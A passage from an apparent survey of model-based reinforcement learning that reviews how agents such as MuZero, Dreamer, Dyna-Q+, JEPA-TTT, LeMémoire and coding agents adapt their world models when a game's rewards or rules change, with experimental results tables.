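Wan and colleagues built an agent that passed. It combined a one-step model with linear functions in which each example affects the predictions for only a few similar situations. It also recomputed the values of randomly chosen earlier states. The agent adapted on Mountain Car even when half of the car's moves were random. The same design with neural networks failed because no buffer size avoided both interference and forgetting.

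### Replay with local forgetting

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed only which records the agent deletes. An ordinary buffer, when full, deletes its oldest record. Theirs deletes the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one. New rewards at the first exit therefore replace old rewards there, and the agent keeps everything it has stored about the second exit.

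The agent has to learn what counts as a neighbourhood. At the start of training it plays at random and fits a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers, by minimising

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + ( β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖² )².

Here s′ is one action away from s, the s̄ are other states drawn at random, and β is a positive constant. The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second keeps the rest apart. The network then stays fixed. Whenever a new record arrives, the agent counts the stored records within a set distance of it and, if there are too many, deletes the oldest of those.

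The method needed an extra change for PlaNet and DreamerV2 because they learn from sequences of moves rather than single moves. Deleting a record would leave a gap in the sequence, so the agent keeps the sequence and blanks out the outdated reward. The dynamics model can keep learning from the movement while the reward predictor ignores that step.

With this buffer, both agents passed the Reacher test, and DreamerV2's predicted reward for the first target fell to about 1. A simpler neural agent passed on Mountain Car and on a small grid world shown as images. On Mountain Car it stored about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and failed. In the grid world, the largest ordinary buffers got close to the best score early in phase 2, then declined as they lost old records that were still useful.

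Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, on tasks that are easy to explore. In the Reacher task, a goal is about 25 actions away on average, and they note that longer tasks would demand more from planning. If the rules of movement changed, the distances between states could change, and the agent would have to keep relearning its neighbourhoods.

### A separate reward predictor for each region

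Local forgetting works but takes time, because the agent discards old records only as fast as it collects new ones. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model instead. The agent groups states by the rewards it found there during early random play, and gives each group its own list of records and its own reward predictor. All groups share one encoder and one dynamics model.

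A classifier detects rewards that don't fit what the agent has seen. When it detects one, the agent finds the group that the reward belongs to, clears that group's list of records, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's reward predictor. Clearing the old records removes the interference, and freezing the rest of the model prevents the new data from overwriting what the agent has learned about other regions.

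In every run the agent settled on three groups: the first exit, the second exit, and everywhere else. It adapted much faster than local forgetting on Mountain Car, the grid world and two Reacher tasks, with both PlaNet and Dreamer. Memory use and running time were about the same as for the ordinary agents. Giving each group its own complete model worked as well, but took three times the memory and running time.

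Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the trap zone slippery in phase 2. The ranking of the methods was similar. The slippery zone changes the rules only mildly, since an agent inside it can't get out anyway and the better exit for agents outside it stays the same. That probably explains how an agent that freezes its dynamics model could still pass.

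The grouping suits this test well because the game has only two places that give rewards, and only one of them changes. It might work less well in a game with rewards all over the screen. There are no results for either remedy with MuZero, whose problems begin with the model.

### Value equivalence

PlaNet and Dreamer train their models to reproduce pictures as well as rewards, so the models have to represent things that don't affect the score. MuZero's approach rests on the idea that this is wasted effort. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, define the update

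(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is one step of evaluating a policy. A model is value equivalent to the real game, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it produces the same updates as the real game for all of them.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about what happens next. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with probability ½ each, and a function v gives A the value 0, B the value 2 and a third state C the value 1. A model that predicts C with certainty gets the same average value as the real environment, 1, so it is value equivalent for v. Yet its L1 error is 2, the largest possible. If a second function gives A and B the value 0 and C the value 5, the real average is 0 and the model's is 5, so the model is not value equivalent for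 both functions.

Each added policy or function can rule out more wrong models, until only the true one is left. In a tabular environment with seven states and two actions, determining all the transition probabilities takes seven linearly independent functions and two policies that choose different actions in every state.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Proper Value Equivalence*, which requires only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. They proved that a model that does this for every deterministic policy is enough for perfect planning, even if it ignores much of the game. If a feature of the state never affects any policy's value, the model can predict anything for that feature.

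That guarantee covers one reward function. If the corridor had a tile in cell 2 that changed colour whenever the agent stepped on it, and the colour earned nothing, a model in which the tile never changes would still give every policy its correct value. It would therefore pass the strictest version of the 2021 definition. But if the new goal were to turn the tile blue, a planner using this model would not find a way to do it, even with a perfect new reward function. Training would not have required the model to learn how the tile changes, because this was irrelevant to the old goal. Training on several rewards would narrow the range of acceptable models, since the model would have to match the value functions of each one.

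### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero's training compares the model with a recorded stretch of play. The agent encodes the first situation, runs the model forward through the recorded actions, and at each step adds up three errors:

- the predicted reward against the real one;
- the predicted value against the rewards that followed plus a later search value;
- the predicted policy against the moves that the search favoured.

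The next state is not among the training targets, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the transition model as having no explicit target. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, this training minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A low bound would mean that the model is nearly value equivalent, but only for the policies that the training covers.

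In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control tasks, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards the agents' models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the real games gave.

The models' predictions were very accurate for one or two steps, but the errors grew with every further step, even for the agent's own policy. The errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. The coverage problem from the previous section therefore occurs even when the game does not change.

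He and colleagues then removed MuZero's learned policy and value function, so that the search relied on the model alone. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the game's true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Even with the policy restored, planning in Breakout did no better than the policy on its own. The Schema Network could plan in variants of Breakout using only a model, which MuZero could not do even in the standard game.

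MuZero nevertheless plays Atari games extremely well, and its search rule helps explain how. At each point in the tree it tries the action with the highest

Q + c × (policy's probability for the action) × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this action),

where Q is the estimated value so far and c changes slowly. An action to which the policy gives 1% gets a bonus 90 times smaller than one with 90% when neither has been tried. The search therefore stays close to what the policy would do anyway, and that is also where the model is accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the model may serve mainly to give MuZero a richer way of representing its policy and values.

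In a game variant, this safeguard would work against the agent. The right move is often one the old policy rarely made, so the search would seldom try it and the model would probably misjudge it. The Mountain Car results fit this account. More randomness at the start of the search helped, but too much sent the search where the model or the values were poor. The study covers only MuZero's original training method. Later agents add a loss that ties predicted latent states to real ones, and He and colleagues expect richer training signals of this kind to generalise better when data are scarce.

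### New policies inside frozen Atari models

Newer agents do train their models to predict what comes next. The July 2026 study *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tested whether such a model is good enough to train a new policy by itself. It first trained five agents in the usual way, with the policy and world model learning together over 100,000 steps of play. It then froze each final model, discarded the policy and trained a new one from scratch entirely inside the model, using the agent's own method. Afterwards, each new policy played 20 games of real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21.

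| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model | Atari games with a lower score, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not run |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 |

The last column shows results on Atari100K, a standard set of 26 games with the same limit on play. DIAMOND is missing there because a single game would have taken about 17 days of computing.

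The study tested each model by having a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside it. The ball vanished, reversed in mid-flight or bounced wrongly off the paddle, and in STORM's model the paddle didn't respond properly to the controls. Rollouts from the agents' original policies had looked fine. Those policies had been trained alongside the models and presumably kept to situations the models handled well.

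Some models produced new policies that scored close to the originals. The new policy from Simulus's model scored 138 in Breakout against the original's 162, and 30.8 in Freeway against 31.6. But the few ties in the full results are weak evidence about the models, because the tied policies never reached a reward in Freeway and collected only the small reward in the opening scene of Private Eye.

A variant is harder for a model than this test, since it adds unfamiliar situations to the familiar ones. If a model isn't good enough to train a new policy for its own game, there is little reason to expect it to be good enough for a changed one. The test is harsher than planning in one respect, because the new policy learns without playing the real game. A planner starts every rollout from the real screen, which limits how far errors can build up. But a model in which the ball disappears within a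 few frames would mislead a planner too.

### Why strong agents can have weak models

The study's explanation is that the training loop doesn't need a reliable simulator. The model only has to produce useful practice close to the current policy's behavior, and new play keeps correcting it. If so, freezing the model partway through should hurt the policy even though the policy keeps training. The table gives each agent's final Pong score when its model never stopped updating, and how many points it gained or lost when the model was frozen after 50%, 75% or 100% of the normal training time. All runs continued to 150%.

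| Agent | Score, never frozen | Change, frozen at 50% | Change, frozen at 75% | Change, frozen at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −20.0 | −22.0 | −22.0 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | −4.6 | −6.3 | −9.4 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | −1.8 | −13.6 | −12.2 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | +5.7 | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −27.6 | −8.8 | −0.4 |

DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER's decline was less clear, and Simulus improved slightly. Freezing earlier was also not consistently worse than freezing later. Constant correction therefore explains at most part of the gap.

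Another possible cause is that the ball has little effect on the training error. The models learn largely by reproducing pictures, and every pixel counts the same. If the ball covers 2 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 picture (about 0.05%), a model can leave it out with almost no increase in error. The study therefore added a second, weighted error term averaged over only the ball's pixels, which an image-segmentation network marked in each frame.

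All the models in this comparison trained on one fixed recording of 100,000 steps of Pong, and the new policies received only images that the frozen models generated.

| Model | Without the ball term | With the ball term |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four of the five improved, but all of them still lost to the built-in opponent. STORM had trouble with the controls, which a better picture of the ball doesn't fix. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters and point to it on the screen, which isn't possible for a rule such as "the ball speeds up after twelve hits".

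These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the study tried three weights for each model and reported the best real Pong score. The choice of weight could decide whether a model improved at all. DreamerV3 improved with a weight of 0.1 but fell to a score of −21 with 0.01 or 1.

Another weakness of the main comparison is that each agent, and each new policy, comes from a single training run. The spread over 20 games measures how much one policy's results vary, but not how much results vary between training runs. Some of the reproduced agents also scored far below their published results outside Pong. TWISTER scored 0 in Freeway, where its published score is 32. Chance is unlikely to explain drops of 15 to 40 points in all five Pong comparisons, but the ranking of the agents could easily change with new training runs.

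The ball experiment used three training runs per model. Repeating it on play collected by STORM instead of DIAMOND changed the result for Simulus: a policy based on its model scored 1.0 without the ball term and 2.8 with it. The choice of recording affected Simulus's score more than adding the ball term did.

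## When the rules themselves change

A planner with an outdated model, like the one in the corridor with reversed keys, keeps making bad plans until something corrects the model. How long this lasts depends on how much play in the changed game the correction takes. The agent may also fail to notice the change and never start correcting its model.

### A blocked path and a new shortcut

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton tested agents in two mazes that changed while the agents were using them. The agents followed a design called Dyna, in which an agent learns from its real moves and also records where each one led. These records serve as its model. After each real move, Sutton's agents made ten imaginary moves in the model and learned from those too. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and sent the agent back to the start.

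In the first maze, a short path to the goal stayed open for 1,000 steps. Sutton then blocked it and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q agents, which stored action values, reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps. A version that stored a separate policy earned almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps, although it also had a model.

In the second maze, only a long path was open for 3,000 steps. Then a shortcut opened and the long path stayed open. The basic Dyna-Q agent never switched to the shortcut.

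In the blocked maze, the agent walks into the barrier and learns that its model is wrong. In the shortcut maze, the model still predicts every step of the long path correctly. Its only error is to include a wall that has been removed, and the agent has no reason to walk into that wall. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course sheet that reprints a page of Sutton and Barto's textbook, adds that more planning makes the agent less likely to discover the shortcut, because the planning uses a model that doesn't include it.

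Occasional random moves hardly help the agent find the shortcut. If it picks one of four directions at random on 10% of its moves, it has a 1 in 40 chance of making any particular move it doesn't prefer. If reaching the shortcut from the usual path takes five such moves in a row, the agent will make them about once in 100 million attempts.

Sutton's remedy was an exploration bonus. When the agent updates its action values, it replaces the reward r with

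r + κ × √n,

where n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ (kappa) sets the size of the bonus. The agent can also imagine actions that it has never tried. Sutton's model assumed that these earn nothing and leave the agent where it is, so only the bonus makes them attractive. In the textbook version, which Mahmood (2020), in *Planning, Learning and Acting*, summarises, the bonus applies only to imagined moves.

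Suppose κ = 0.01 and the agent loses 0.3 points by making a detour to check an old wall. If we ignore the smaller bonuses along the way, the detour becomes worthwhile after 900 steps, when the bonus reaches 0.01 × √900 = 0.3. If the wall is still there, the agent has lost 0.3 points and the step count n resets to zero.

Only the agent with the bonus, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut. It earned slightly less than the others while the second maze stayed the same, and Sutton noted that it would eventually do worse in a maze that never changes. He suggested adjusting the bonus to how often the world changes. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (1996), Dayan and Sejnowski derived such bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compared their method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

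AutumnBench tests the ability to notice a change separately from the ability to respond to it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduced this set of 129 problems in small grid worlds. In the change-detection problems, the agent first explores a world freely. It then plays a version of that world in which one rule changes, and has to name the time step when the change happens. The right step scores 1, a later step gets partial credit, and an earlier step scores 0. Because a false alarm scores lower than a late answer, an agent shouldn't treat every surprise as a new rule.

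### Three ways to repair a model

An agent that has seen evidence of a change can infer a hidden property of the game, update the model's weights or edit a written rule. The sliding puck from the section on planning shows how these differ. In the old game, a push of strength a changed the puck's speed by a, but in the new game it changes the speed by half as much. The agent pushes with strength 0.8 and the speed changes by 0.4.

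Suppose the model already has a grip term g, so that speed changes by g × a. The agent can calculate g = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 from this one push, and the model is correct again. This works only if the model was built with such a term or learned one from games with different grip.

A neural network has no labelled term for grip, so the agent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error. With a single weight w that starts at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, w is 0.936 after the first step and about 0.53 after 20 steps on the same push. A real network has a very large number of weights and can fit one push in many ways, so it needs varied examples.

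If the model is a written program, a person or a language model can replace "the speed changes by a" with "the speed changes by half of a" in a single edit, but they first have to work out which edit is correct.

If the new game turned every push sideways instead, the agent that can adjust only g would see no forward motion and set g to 0. The other two repairs could in principle represent the new rule.

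### JEPA-TTT: updating only the predictor

The most detailed test of weight updates combined with an unchanged planner is *JEPA-TTT*, from 2026. It uses the same kind of model as LeWorldModel. Before the change, the researchers trained one model per task on 3,000 episodes and then fitted the reward predictor. During play in the changed game, the agent repeats these steps:

1. The planner uses the cross-entropy method with 256 sequences of 25 actions, and refines them over six rounds. The frozen reward predictor scores the predicted states.
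2. The agent carries out the first five actions of the best plan.
3. It adds the new pictures and actions to a store of everything it has seen since the change.
4. It draws 64 stretches of play at random from the store and makes one small update that reduces the predictor's error on them.
5. It plans again with the updated predictor.

The updated weights and the store carry over from one episode to the next. The updates need no rewards, because the pictures show whether a prediction was right. The encoder stays frozen because its output is the target for the predictor, and a moving target would make the updates unstable. Changing the encoder could also make the reward predictor predict the wrong rewards from the latent states.

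The researchers altered four simulated tasks in two ways each. They left the task's score, the appearance and the starting positions alone, and changed only how commands produce motion:

- Push-T: the pusher moves at a right angle to its command, or the block moves at a right angle to the way it should when the pusher touches it.
- Two-Room: the direction of movement turns by up to 75 degrees, depending on where the agent stands. One version depends on the horizontal position only, the other on both coordinates.
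- Reacher: the arm's motor command turns by up to 155 or 165 degrees, depending on its pose.
- Cube, here a task of reaching a point above a cube: the commands for the three directions interfere with one another, or each command drives a different direction one step late.

Each agent played 500 episodes after the change. Every 50 episodes, the researchers measured its score, between 0 and 1, on the same 100 test episodes. The table gives the average height of the score curve over three runs. The PPO agent had learned the original task and kept training on the changed one with the real rewards.

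| Task and change | Frozen model | PPO | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, pusher turned | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.378 |
| Push-T, block turned | 0.127 | 0.219 | 0.186 | 0.555 |
| Two-Room, one coordinate | 0.557 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.728 |
| Two-Room, both coordinates | 0.211 | 0.426 | 0.203 | 0.725 |
| Reacher, up to 155° | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.619 |
| Reacher, up to 165° | 0.369 | 0.377 | 0.418 | 0.518 |
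| Cube, interference | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.271 | 0.530 |
| Cube, late and swapped | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.173 | 0.513 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.279 | 0.297 | 0.571 |

JEPA-TTT did best on all eight changes. After 500 episodes, its error in predicting five model steps ahead had fallen by 83% on average, ranging from 45% to 99%. It used the same planner, encoder and reward predictor as the frozen agent, so its plans improved because its predictions did.

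PPO had access to real rewards but gained little from them. One reason is that it did not reliably find the door in the two-room task. Across three runs with the one-coordinate change, the policy never left the first room in one, found the door after about 350 episodes in another, and found it within 50 in the third.

Wang and colleagues' AdaJEPA also updates its model after each new observation, but it restores the original weights at the start of every episode. In most of these tasks, an episode lasts 50 actions and the agent replans every five, so AdaJEPA makes only ten updates before it loses them. The comparison doesn't test AdaJEPA entirely as designed, because it normally plans toward a goal picture and here had to use the reward predictor. A separate experiment isolated the effect of the reset by comparing two versions that made the same number of updates, using only data from the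 current episode. The one that kept its weights between episodes averaged 0.637, and the one that reset them averaged 0.273, about the same as the frozen model.

Adaptation does not always restore full performance. On the original Reacher task, the frozen model scored almost 1.00. On the changed versions, the adapted model's best scores were 0.76 and 0.69, while a new model trained on 3,000 episodes of each version scored almost 1.00. On the other six changes, JEPA-TTT came within 0.08 of a model trained this way.

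The Push-T results are harder to interpret because the frozen model scored only 0.27 even on the original task and never fully succeeded there. The adapted model's best scores on the changed versions (0.49 and 0.62) are both higher than that, but extra practice on the original task also raised the score, to 0.36. Some of the gain may therefore come from additional training and not from learning the new rule.

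Five hundred episodes is also a lot of play, which is 25,000 actions in three of the tasks and 150,000 in Push-T. In each test, the rules change once and stay changed. The researchers didn't test whether the adapted model still works under the old rules, which matters if the game switches back. Like the basic Dyna-Q agent, JEPA-TTT learns only from the moves its planner chooses. The eight changes affect moves the agent makes all the time, so they don't test whether it would discover a new shortcut.

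### Reading the new physics from a memory

*LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) keeps all its model's weights fixed during play. The model infers hidden properties of the game, such as friction or motor delay, from a record of its own moves.

A model trained on many versions of a game learns an average of them if its inputs don't identify the version. If a push moves the block 10 pixels in half of the versions and 5 pixels in the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 7.5 pixels, which is wrong in both. The model needs an extra input that identifies the version.

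LeMémoire produces this input from a memory. Each entry holds a short stretch of latent states and actions, the latent state that followed, and the "surprise", the difference between that latent state and what a model of the original game would predict. A small network compresses all the entries into a code of 16 numbers, which the predictor takes as an additional input. During training, each example comes with a memory of other moves from the same version of the game, so the network learns which features of the past help to predict the next state. During play, the agent adds every move to the memory, computes a new code and replans.

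They tested it on 82 conditions across Push-T, Reacher and a cube task. Some conditions were within the range of physics covered in training, while others were outside it, involved new kinds of change such as a tilted table, or combined several changes. The table shows Push-T success rates in per cent. All five rows use the same basic model, trained on the same varied versions of the game.

| Agent | Inside the range | Outside the range | New kinds of change | Several changes |
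|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| No memory, with AdaJEPA's updates | 55.0 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| Memory cleared after each episode | 67.9 | 59.8 | 75.2 | 42.0 |
| Memory from a different version | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Full memory | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement from LeMémoire's memory comes after one episode. In four versions with altered commands or a stronger pusher, the model's prediction of where a push would leave the block was off by 31 pixels with an empty memory, 12 pixels after one episode and 10 pixels after 150. JEPA-TTT was still improving over hundreds of episodes, but it started from a model trained on one set of rules and had to learn kinds of changes it had never seen, whereas LeMémoire had done the slow part of the learning in advance.

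When a game had several changes at once, a memory from a different version gave a lower success rate than no memory. The same could happen just after a rule changes, when the memory still describes the old game. Pinon and colleagues tested this by switching versions every 25 episodes. An agent that kept only its last 50 moves adapted again within about ten episodes and still beat both the model without memory and AdaJEPA.

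The method also helped less in other tests. On Reacher outside the training range, the same basic model with memory succeeded only 29% of the time, although that was about twice AdaJEPA's rate. On new kinds of change in the cube task, AdaJEPA did better, with 66% against 61%.

The two papers found opposite effects from keeping weight updates between episodes. Doing so more than doubled the score in *JEPA-TTT*, but Pinon and colleagues found that it lowered AdaJEPA's success. This may be because their starting model was trained on many versions of the physics, while the one in *JEPA-TTT* was trained on a single version, but neither experiment tests that explanation.

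Updating weights can also damage a model that already worked well. When the JEPA-TTT researchers let the agent keep learning on the original Reacher task, its score fell from almost 1.00 to an average of 0.94, though its scores on the other tasks didn't fall. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on a simulated robot arm. JEPA-TTT and AdaJEPA both lowered the success rate by more than five points when nothing about the robot had changed.

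RoboAda avoids this by weighing three explanations against one another: nothing has changed, the robot scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on its state, for example because it has just picked up something heavy. After each group of actions, RoboAda uses a model of the original robot to infer which command would have produced the observed motion. If the robot received a command of 10 but moved as the original would have for 5, its actuators seem to have half their original strength. RoboAda gives an explanation more weight only if it predicts new motions well, then adjusts the next commands accordingly. It identified the true strength within four to six groups of actions.

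Across five policies and eleven physical changes, the average success rate rose from 27.8% to 62.9%, with each policy kept frozen. A policy can therefore still work after some rule changes without a planner, if the old plan is still right and only the commands that carry it out are wrong. Correcting the commands won't help if a wall blocks the path.

### How many examples a single rule takes

The scores so far mix many rules together, so they don't show how much experience any one rule requires. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measures this in ARC-AGI-3, the set of grid games with unstated rules and goals, counting each occurrence of a rule as one exposure. Its test, MechEval, uses the games' code to identify which rule changed which cells at every move. It covers 69 rules that recur during play, in 20 games.

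Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a game's rules. About 50 of a frame's 4,096 cells change in an average move, so a model that copies the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right without knowing any rules. Even among the cells that change, common events such as the player's movement would outweigh a rule that applies only a few times. MechEval therefore scores each rule separately, and only on the cells that the rule changed.

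WARC, the model tested, is a neural network that predicts the next frame from the last three frames and actions. Onoda and colleagues trained it on recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. They then ran it on recordings of an unfamiliar game, where it predicted each frame before receiving it. After every move, it made 20 small weight updates on a mixture of recent and older moves. A rule counts as learned once the model's average accuracy over all exposures so far reaches 70% and stays there.

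WARC learned only about one in five rules within ten exposures, half within 36, and 62% within 100. It never met the standard for 31% of the rules. The table compares WARC with three variants. The accuracy columns give the average over all rules, up to the stated number of exposures.

| Version | Accuracy up to 10 exposures | Accuracy up to 100 exposures | Rules never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1% | 73.8% | 31.4% |
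| Frozen after training on other games | 17.5% | 18.4% | 95.7% |
| Updated, but without earlier training | 16.4% | 36.8% | 75.8% |
| Memory of the game instead of weight updates | 21.5% | 23.8% | 85.5% |

The last row contrasts with LeMémoire, where a memory worked better than weight updates. LeMémoire had trained on many variations of one game's physics, and most of its test conditions were further variations or combinations of these. Each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own rules, so the model has to learn something new rather than recognise a familiar kind of change. The difference may also come from the design of each memory.

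The updates did little to improve WARC's accuracy on rules that never fired in the update data. When Onoda and colleagues withheld the moves in which a particular rule fired and made the same number of updates on the remaining moves, the model's accuracy on that rule stayed close to the frozen model's.

WARC's learning also carried over only partly to new situations. Onoda and colleagues let it learn from the first level of one recording, stopped the updates and tested it on other people's recordings of the same game. It predicted moves it hadn't seen, but less accurately than familiar ones. Its predictions were better for a known move from a new position than for a move in a new direction. On the second level, accuracy dropped further, slightly for key presses and much more for mouse clicks.

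Better predictions helped an agent play. Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a simple program that explores a game by trying actions it hasn't tried before. WARC predicted the result of each untried action, and the agent chose the one predicted to lead to the least familiar frame. Like Sutton's bonus, this favours the unknown. Within 1,000 actions, the explorer alone cleared the first level in 30% of runs. The success rate was 32% with a frozen WARC, 46% with an updating WARC, and 61% with a perfect model of the game.

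On the benchmark's 100-point efficiency scale, these agents scored between 0.17 and 1.44, while Twin, the coding agent that writes the game's rules as a program, scored 93.3 on the full set of 25 public games. The explorer doesn't try to work out the goal, and even with a perfect model it cleared no level in four of the 20 games. The scores therefore reflect the explorer's limits more than those of neural models. MechEval doesn't include goals, because the agent reaches a goal only once per level, which gives the model no repeated exposures.

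### Editing written rules

Twin repairs its program after a single wrong prediction, but the rules of its games are not deliberately changed. Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberate change in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*. They ran the test on JAXtari, a newer platform from their group, which also built HackAtari.

Their agent, called an explicit symbolic behavioral model (ESBM), has two main parts. One is a set of weighted rules for choosing actions, such as avoiding a hazard at a certain distance. The other is a list of mechanisms, which describe what an action will do to the objects, the score and the player's lives. A language model proposes small edits to either part. The system accepts an edit if it improves at least one of four measures without making the others much worse:

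- the game score;
- the share of questions about the game that the model answers correctly, with evidence;
- the accuracy of its predictions on recorded play;
- the accuracy of its predictions in new experiments.

For the experiments, the system saves a state of the real game, runs the same actions in the game and in the list of mechanisms, and compares the results. This can expose a rule that fits the recordings by coincidence, because the system can choose actions that no recording contains. The method works only if the game can return to a saved state.

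To test recovery, Shindo and colleagues sped up the monkeys in Kangaroo, the loss of oxygen in Seaquest and the falling bombs in King Kong. PPO then continued its ordinary training in the changed game and ESBM continued its cycle of edits, both with the same amount of play. The table gives each agent's score in the changed game as a percentage of its score in the original.

| Change | PPO, at first | PPO, after more play | ESBM, at first | ESBM, after more play |
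|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, faster monkeys | 54 | 66 | 71 | 94 |
| Seaquest, faster loss of oxygen | 46 | 60 | 65 | 90 |
| King Kong, faster bombs | 38 | 53 | 61 | 86 |

ESBM lost less at first and then recovered more. It also started with much higher scores, 104,010 in Kangaroo against PPO's 3,800, so each percentage point is many more game points for ESBM than for PPO.

We can't tell how much of the recovery came from the list of mechanisms, because the language model also edits ESBM's action rules. Those rules choose each move without searching through future moves as a planner would. The natural control would be the researchers' version that edited only for a higher score, with no questions or predictions to check, but the recovery comparison doesn't include it.

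The mechanisms were also not accurate enough for long plans. In the branching experiments, ESBM correctly predicted 61% of the changes in Kangaroo, 55% in Seaquest and 38% in King Kong. The best simpler model, a decision tree, correctly predicted between 14% and 21%.

### Reading the change in the source code

When someone has written down the new rules, an agent may not need to play at all. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a game's source code to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write a program that plays the game. The program chooses its moves from the same observations as any other player, without calling a language model.

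They then took programs written for one version of a game and ran them on other versions. If a program did badly or couldn't run, the coding agent could revise it once, using the old program, a description of the new task and the game's code. It could not play the new version or see any results. The table gives the percentage of successes or wins before and after the revision. In the first game, a player crosses a grid with moving obstacles. The second is a battle between two teams of marines in the strategy game StarCraft.

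| Version | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid (original) | 100 | not needed |
| Obstacles, 16 × 16 grid | 83.7 | 100 |
| Obstacles, 6 × 6 grid, random layout | 15.3 | 100 |
| Obstacles, 5 × 5 grid, random layout | 18.7 | 100 |
| 8 marines against 9 (original) | 85.3 | not needed |
| 10 against 11 | could not run | 94.3 |
| 5 against 6 | could not run | 13.7 |
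| 27 against 30 | could not run | 0 |

In the grid game, reading the code completely replaced practice. In StarCraft, the revision fixed the input format but kept tactics that worked only for a battle of about the original size. When a second experiment changed how much the player could see, one revision again restored nearly perfect play in four grid games. In the 8-against-9 battle, though, the wider view had raised the original program's win rate to 97.7%, and the revision, which the agent couldn't test, lowered it to 71.3%.

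These variants alter the layout, the number of units or what the player can see, but not how a move works. Zhang and colleagues didn't test rule changes, but the method should suit them at least as well, because reversed keys or a faster obstacle would change a few lines of the code. Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee good control, though. On BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to learn to walk, DreamerV3 did better than the programs written from the source code.

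Reading the source code mainly saves the coding agent practice. When the agent could repeatedly test and revise its programs, it solved all four grid games perfectly even without the code. Across 16 tasks, access to the code raised the average score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five.

The source code of a changed game would be even more useful to a planner, because it is already a perfect dynamics model that the planner could run unmodified. Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with agents that learn a policy or a world model from play, but not with a planner that uses the game's own code to search for plans. Such a planner would be a strong competitor in the small grid games. In a large StarCraft battle, there might be too many possible plans to search, and a program that encodes good tactics could win even against a planner with a perfect model.
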